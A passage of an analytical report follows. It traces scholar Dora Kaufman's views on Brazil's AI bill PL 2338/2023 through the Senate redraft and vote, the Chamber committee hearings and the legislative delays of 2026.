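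Kaufman proposed a council of sector regulators and university research institutes, with a rotating secretariat. The council would take the bill as its starting point, study the problems in each field and propose a framework. It might later become the central body that coordinates enforcement. This was a small change from 2022, when she was uncomfortable with the idea of a single agency, though she still wanted the sector agencies to have the leading role.

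Celina Bottino, of the Institute for Technology and Society, welcomed the council as a way to bring in more research. Renata Mielli, who coordinated Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, agreed that the Senate should be very cautious. João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, thought the bill's format suited the challenge but agreed with Kaufman on sector rules and saw no great urgency.

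Kaufman had a good point about expertise. As she said, speaking for ten minutes at a hearing is very different from working together for months. But she gave the council no deadline. She also said companies would take part through forums with their regulators, but she described no similar route for people affected by AI systems. She said only that the Senate could add other organisations it considered necessary.

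In her closing remarks, she said her research had found no case in which AI had significantly changed an election result, although it did not focus on elections. She recommended *Network Propaganda*, a 2018 book by Yochai Benkler and others. She said it found that Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to target voters, had practically no effect on the 2016 US election.

Earlier in the hearing, Tainá Junquilho, a law professor and member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, said an MIT study showed that Cambridge Analytica's algorithms were 70% effective at influencing behaviour and votes. The study tested political adverts in survey experiments and did not measure the effect of Cambridge Analytica's work, so it does not refute Kaufman.

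Kaufman said that the conditions existed for using AI to confuse voters and that the electoral court should prepare to intervene. Her paper describes disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as threats to democracy. The electoral court banned deepfakes in campaigns in February 2024, before either house had passed a risk-based AI law. This supports her view that sector bodies can act effectively. She said nothing specific about journalism at the hearing.

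### The case for acting sooner

Junquilho told the same hearing that time was short, because Brazil would hold elections in more than 5,000 municipalities in 2024 and the state could not simply wait to see what happened. She also called the choice between regulation and innovation a false dilemma. Kaufman and the other speakers at a 2024 panel agreed on this point, according to Serpro's *Uma regulação eficiente da IA terá que ser feita por muitas mãos*.

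The two were also close on enforcement. Junquilho suggested either a supervisory body in which every sector agency had a seat or sector regulators working with a central one. They differed mainly on when to set up such a body. Junquilho wanted the law to create it, but Kaufman wanted it in place before the law was written so that it could help with the drafting.

Azevedo and colleagues based their case for regulation on harm that had already happened, including wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and discrimination in credit models. They too thought the bill was unfinished, and wanted it to ban facial recognition for public security and give regulators and research centres access to the data used to train generative AI. But they proposed making these changes by amending the bill in Congress, and supplied replacement wording for many of its articles.

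The ANPD's analysis weakens Kaufman's claim that Brazil was unprepared, though it contains no argument for urgency. Machado and colleagues endorsed the bill's combination of risk classes and individual rights, and showed that the data protection law already had similar tools. That law requires impact reports for some uses of personal data, for example, and lets the ANPD audit automated decisions for discrimination. The ANPD had also put AI on its regulatory agenda for 2023 and 2024.

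They found a conflict with the data protection law that needed fixing. The bill set a stricter threshold for requesting a review and did not mention the older rule. They also warned that a new regulator could lead to overlapping rules and double penalties, and recommended giving the ANPD the central role. The authority had an obvious interest in that recommendation, though the risk of overlap was real.

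Brazil had recently passed its data protection law before anyone was ready to enforce it. The president signed it in August 2018, most of it took effect in September 2020, and fines became possible only in August 2021. The Senate could have handled the shortage of standards and trained inspectors in the same way, by voting on the AI bill and delaying its duties. The missing rules for language models were a better reason to hold back the vote, because even with a later start date, the bank, the software firm and the model's developer would not have known what each of them had to do.

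## The Senate's redraft and vote, and the Chamber, 2024 to 2026

The temporary committee did not take up Kaufman's idea of a council that would study AI before anyone wrote the law. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, presented a substitute text for PL 2338/2023 on 24 April 2024. A response from the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), dated 8 May, covers only a few points because the deadline for comments was short. Gomes published a revised version on 7 June, and the Senate debated it in plenary on 11 June. He told the session that the committee would vote the next day and the full Senate a week later.

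Neither vote took place on schedule. The committee was still holding hearings on risk categories on 1 July (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 17ª Reunião*, 2024) and on self-regulation on 4 September (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 22ª Reunião*, 2024). It approved a text on 5 December, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December. Pacheco's bill went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to its official record.

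### The redraft of June 2024

In the Senate debate on 11 June 2024, Gomes ruled out a law made only of principles, which he called deregulation (Senado Federal, *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2024). He kept the risk classes but eased the burden on companies in other ways.

Gomes dropped the filed bill's strict liability for high-risk systems and left liability to the consumer code and the Civil Code. Marcos Barbosa Pinto, the finance ministry's secretary for economic reforms, welcomed the change but saw a problem in the wording. The Civil Code already imposes strict liability for unusually risky activities, so a court might apply it to every system on the high-risk list, including a diagnostic tool that a doctor uses with care.

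Gomes also took credit scoring off the high-risk list. Barbosa Pinto defended this, saying that Brazilian consumers paid average interest of about 10% a month, against 10% a year in Europe, and that many were already too deep in debt. Refusing a loan at that rate did less harm, he said, and new lenders needed algorithms to compete with a few dominant banks. Estela Aranha, who had served on the commission of jurists, replied that scoring models could reproduce racial and gender inequality even when their criteria looked neutral. As a compromise, she proposed requiring lenders to assess their models for discrimination without taking on the other high-risk duties. This would have met Barbosa Pinto's concern about new lenders fairly well, and he too accepted that the bill might need a rule on discrimination.

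The redraft created a national system, known as the SIA, to supervise AI. Sector agencies would regulate and inspect AI in their own fields. A central authority, which the June text did not name, would coordinate them and cover any sector without an agency.

### What Kaufman asked the senators to do

Kaufman spoke by video from São Luís, where she was attending a forum linked to the G20. She called the redraft far better than the first version but said it "ainda não está madura para ser votada" (is not yet ready for a vote). She asked for more time for public debate.

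On governance, she welcomed the larger role for sector agencies, which she had wanted since 2022. She liked the SIA but saw no need for a central authority and did not know who could fill that role. She said the ANPD and its European counterparts had struggled to regulate and inspect. She preferred an executive secretariat that would rotate among the system's members. She could not tell how a planned mediation chamber within the federal administration would fit in. She wanted Brazil's law to contribute to global governance, with a place for the Global South alongside the United States and Europe.

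She found the rights of affected people too vague and wanted them standardised, partly to avoid a flood of lawsuits. She also found the principle of human supervision too vague, because people make decisions throughout the development of any AI system and the draft did not specify what further supervision it required. She objected to the exemption for AI in open and free formats, since those systems can cause harm too. In 2023 her only criticism of the treatment of open-source systems had been that it was unclear.

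Kaufman said enforcement might be harder than deciding what the law should cover. The draft told suppliers to classify their systems partly by "good sector practices", which she considered too general unless the sector regulators spelled them out. She asked for specific environmental duties and indicators, because current AI needs so much data and computing power. Later in the speech, she doubted that the clauses on work, sustainability, copyright and training belonged in the bill, and suggested a national strategy instead. That is hard to reconcile with her request for environmental duties, because a strategy would not normally bind companies.

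On innovation, Kaufman asked the senators to keep the regulatory sandbox and the incentives for self-regulation. The second request is surprising because self-regulation was the approach she had trusted least in her paper. The bill would at least let an authority with the power to fine oversee the companies' codes, although she did not give this as her reason. She thought the duties for high-risk systems, including the algorithmic impact assessment, were still so complex and costly that they would favour large companies, but she did not estimate the costs. She acknowledged the draft's special treatment of small firms but wanted more care there, because generative AI had benefited small firms proportionally more than large ones.

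### The replies in the debate

Gomes agreed that the text needed adjustments but refused to delay the bill for them. He said lawmakers could still improve it in committee, in plenary and in the Chamber, and that shelving it would not make it better. Several stages did remain, though the Senate could add nothing new after the Chamber's vote.

Several speakers wanted a lighter law than Kaufman did. Marcelo Almeida, of the software association Abes, said the legislation had grown from the ten articles of PL 21/2020 to 74, and estimated that 95% of it concerned rights, duties and obligations. He preferred a law based on principles. Senator Marcos Pontes feared that detailed definitions would be out of date as soon as the law took effect.

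Rony Vainzof, who spoke for the São Paulo commerce federation Fecomercio, asked what existing law failed to cover. He said the data protection law already dealt with biased use of personal data, and the consumer code dealt with errors. His point is fair on compensation but less convincing on prevention, because neither law requires the developer of a hiring tool to test it for bias before selling it. Vainzof also cited a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion. CEPS, the research institute whose data the think tank used, disputed the calculation, partly because the Act's main duties cover only a minority of AI systems.

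The lawyer Ana Paula Bialer made a narrower objection to using large-scale use as a criterion for high risk, since AI normally works on a large scale. A pharmacy's stock-control program could therefore face the same requirements as a system that screens job applicants.

Ana Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília, argued against relying on principles. She said a vague law either has no effect or leaves judges to fill in the details case by case, which gives companies less certainty. She also warned that harmful practices would become harder to reverse the longer Congress waited. Aranha said it might have been reasonable to call regulation premature five years earlier, but it no longer was.

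Laura Schertel Mendes, who had been the jurists' rapporteur, gave the best answer to Kaufman's proposal for a rotating secretariat. She argued that fundamental rights are the same in every sector, so a central authority has to harmonise their protection while the agencies contribute their expertise. Gomes's rule for sectors without an agency adds a practical reason for a central authority, since a secretariat that only coordinated would leave nobody in charge of a shop's chatbot or a recruiter's screening tool.

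A year later, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) defended the Senate's text. They wrote that senators had discussed and improved the bill for a year and a half, and described a debate about Brazil's need for robust rules, given the risk that AI could amplify inequality and deepen the country's technological dependence. The long discussion is good evidence that the vote was not rushed, but it does not fill the gaps that Kaufman listed. In September 2025, Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist, told the Chamber's committee that the bill's definition of AI was also imprecise.

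### The text the Senate approved

Vainzof had asked the senators to delete the duty to assess every system's risk before launch, and a later amendment proposed the same, according to a Senado Federal opinion. The approved text makes the assessment a good practice instead of a duty, except for developers of general-purpose and generative systems, who must still carry it out. The shop whose chatbot starts deciding who may pay in instalments would need no assessment, even at launch. All the high-risk duties still apply to a system on the high-risk list, but its developer might not notice that it belongs there. Kaufman had asked for clearer criteria but not for the assessment to become optional.

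The high-risk list became narrower. In health care, it now covers only tools that assist diagnosis or treatment and pose a relevant risk to patients, so an appointment scheduler no longer qualifies. Days before the vote, the committee also removed from the list systems that select and recommend content on a large scale, such as the algorithms behind social media feeds. Opposition senators had demanded this. Kaufman is not known to have commented on the removal.

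Credit scoring did not return to the high-risk list. This matters because the approved text grants the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review only for high-risk systems. The woman whose bank refused her a loan would have to argue that credit is an "essential" private service, which the list covers, or rely on the older data protection law.

The final text keeps the June solution on liability and adds that a judge must shift the burden of proof to the company when the way a system works makes it excessively hard for the victim to prove her case. This does not go as far as the strict liability proposed in 2023, but it deals with opacity much better than PL 21/2020 did.

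The text names the ANPD as coordinator of the SIA. Brasil de Fato (2024) also quoted Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, who said the text guaranteed a minimum of safety but the Chamber should still take up new amendments and subjects.

The largest addition is a set of rules on copyright, where the 2023 bill had only a short exception for data mining. Developers must publish a summary of the protected works they used. Owners can forbid the use of their works, and commercial developers must pay for those they use. Research institutions, museums, libraries and similar bodies may mine texts and data without permission if they have no commercial purpose.

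### Urgency in 2024 and haste in 2023

At a conference in Brasília in 2024, while the bill was still in the Senate, Kaufman said "Precisamos de regras" (We need rules), because society was adopting AI so fast. According to the Serpro article reporting this, she argued that regulation was urgently needed, though she had warned against haste a year earlier.

These positions are compatible, because in 2023 she opposed a vote on an unfinished text, not a law itself. She took the same view of the redraft in June 2024, even though it dealt with several of her earlier objections.

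| Kaufman's objection in 2023 | Text approved in December 2024 | Her view in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear roles in the supply chain | Separate roles for developer, distributor and deployer | No comment |
| Nothing on generative AI | Specific duties for general-purpose and generative systems | Opposed the exemption for open formats |
| Sector agencies should lead | Agencies regulate their own fields; the ANPD coordinates | Welcomed the agencies' role; opposed a central authority |
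| No standards or tools for inspectors | Mostly left to later regulation | Asked again for standards |
| Complexity that favours large companies | Lighter treatment for small firms | Still too complex and costly |

The redraft met Kaufman's conditions on the scope of the law better than those on enforcement. But she still did not say how much more time the Senate should take or which changes would persuade her to support a vote. If rules are urgent, delaying them for further debate does harm, and she did not weigh that harm against the benefit of a better text. The Senate took six more months, and she has made no known statement on whether the result satisfied her.

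She was also inconsistent about the burden on companies. At the Brasília conference she said it was too early to judge how heavy the bill's obligations would be in practice, because that would depend on the sector agencies. In June she called the duties for high-risk systems too complex and costly. The conference report doesn't give the month of the event, so it is unclear which opinion came first.

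### Kaufman before the Chamber's committee

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Canziani had been the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020. In an interview with Congresso em Foco (2025), she promised a more technical and pluralistic debate. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) provided for hearings, followed by a report and a vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

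Kaufman testified on 16 September. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) summarised the hearing for the committee in *Informação Técnica*. Her main complaint was again about governance. She said the approved text did not make the sector agencies' leading role explicit, and she wanted them to have the final word in their own fields to avoid clashes with the ANPD. For sectors without an agency, she now proposed that the ministries regulate through new departments. The SIA would have a rotating coordinator, elected by its members for two years, who would harmonise rules and share good practice.

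This proposal fills the gap in her 2024 plan, but ministries would be less independent than an agency whose directors have fixed terms, because ministers answer to the president and can change with each government. Kaufman also argued that the ANPD's expertise was in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve. That may be true of AI as a whole, but the high-risk list includes hiring, health care and access to benefits, which nearly always involve personal data.

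Her comments on rights focused on copyright. She warned that the articles on generative AI could mean the death of that technology in Brazil if left unchanged. She wanted the law to judge what a system produces and to treat training on protected works as lawful. The culture ministry would lead a separate revision of the copyright law, and the relevant bodies would study an opt-out and a collective fund to pay authors. She said models needed training in Portuguese to serve Brazilians well and preserve their culture. She also said many creators who opposed AI were using it heavily.

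Kaufman's prediction was too strong for the evidence she gave. Dalton Morato, who represented book publishers, had noted at the June 2024 debate that OpenAI was already paying *Le Monde* and *El País* for licences, so payment and generative AI can coexist. But a developer can negotiate with two newspapers far more easily than with millions of authors, and a Brazilian start-up has less money for licences than OpenAI. Her concern about national models is therefore more persuasive than her claim about generative AI as a whole.

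Kaufman repeated that a law would be ineffective without the means to implement it and inspect compliance, and added that Congress should have ways to hold ministries and agencies to account. She also criticised the rule on labelling synthetic content because it refers to a widely recognised international standard, which she said did not exist. C2PA, an industry specification for recording the origin of images, was already in use, but platforms and developers applied it unevenly, so her doubt was reasonable.

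Kaufman recommended a flexible law of principles to leave room for innovation, with the sector agencies in the lead and instruments of inspection. This brought her closer to the companies that had asked for principles in June 2024, and to Caroline Tauk's defence of PL 21/2020. The inspection powers remained an important difference, since their absence was one of her main objections in 2021. She had once complained that principles were too abstract to put into practice, but now she relied on the agencies and ministries to make them concrete, and recognised that these bodies would need training first.

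Others at the hearing wanted different changes. Renan Gaya, of the federal government's digital secretariat, proposed making the preliminary risk assessment compulsory again, using a simplified method that the authority would publish within two years. Jonathan Goudinho, of IBM Brasil, said the duties for general-purpose models were too heavy and applied even to open and free ones. He also objected that the text made both developer and deployer responsible for the impact assessment. He said a company that offers a language model to anyone cannot know whether a customer will use it in a shop or to diagnose disease. He proposed that the developer supply the information and the deployer assess the use. This would be a sensible answer to the question Kaufman raised in 2023 about shared duties.

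### The delays of 2026

By May 2026 the government had sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA, as Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported. Under the Constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal executive bodies, so companies could have challenged a supervisory system based on a senator's bill alone.

On 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. He had reason to seek agreement first, since the Senate would make the final decision on the Chamber's changes. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that the vote was postponed in July until after the October elections. Meanwhile,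 companies had to comply with the electoral court's AI rules for the campaign. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

Kaufman discussed AI's effects on art, advertising, authorship and Brazilian culture in an interview for Meio & Mensagem's *Falas WW #64* (2026), published on 27 October. There is no known 2026 statement by her on PL 2338/2023 itself.
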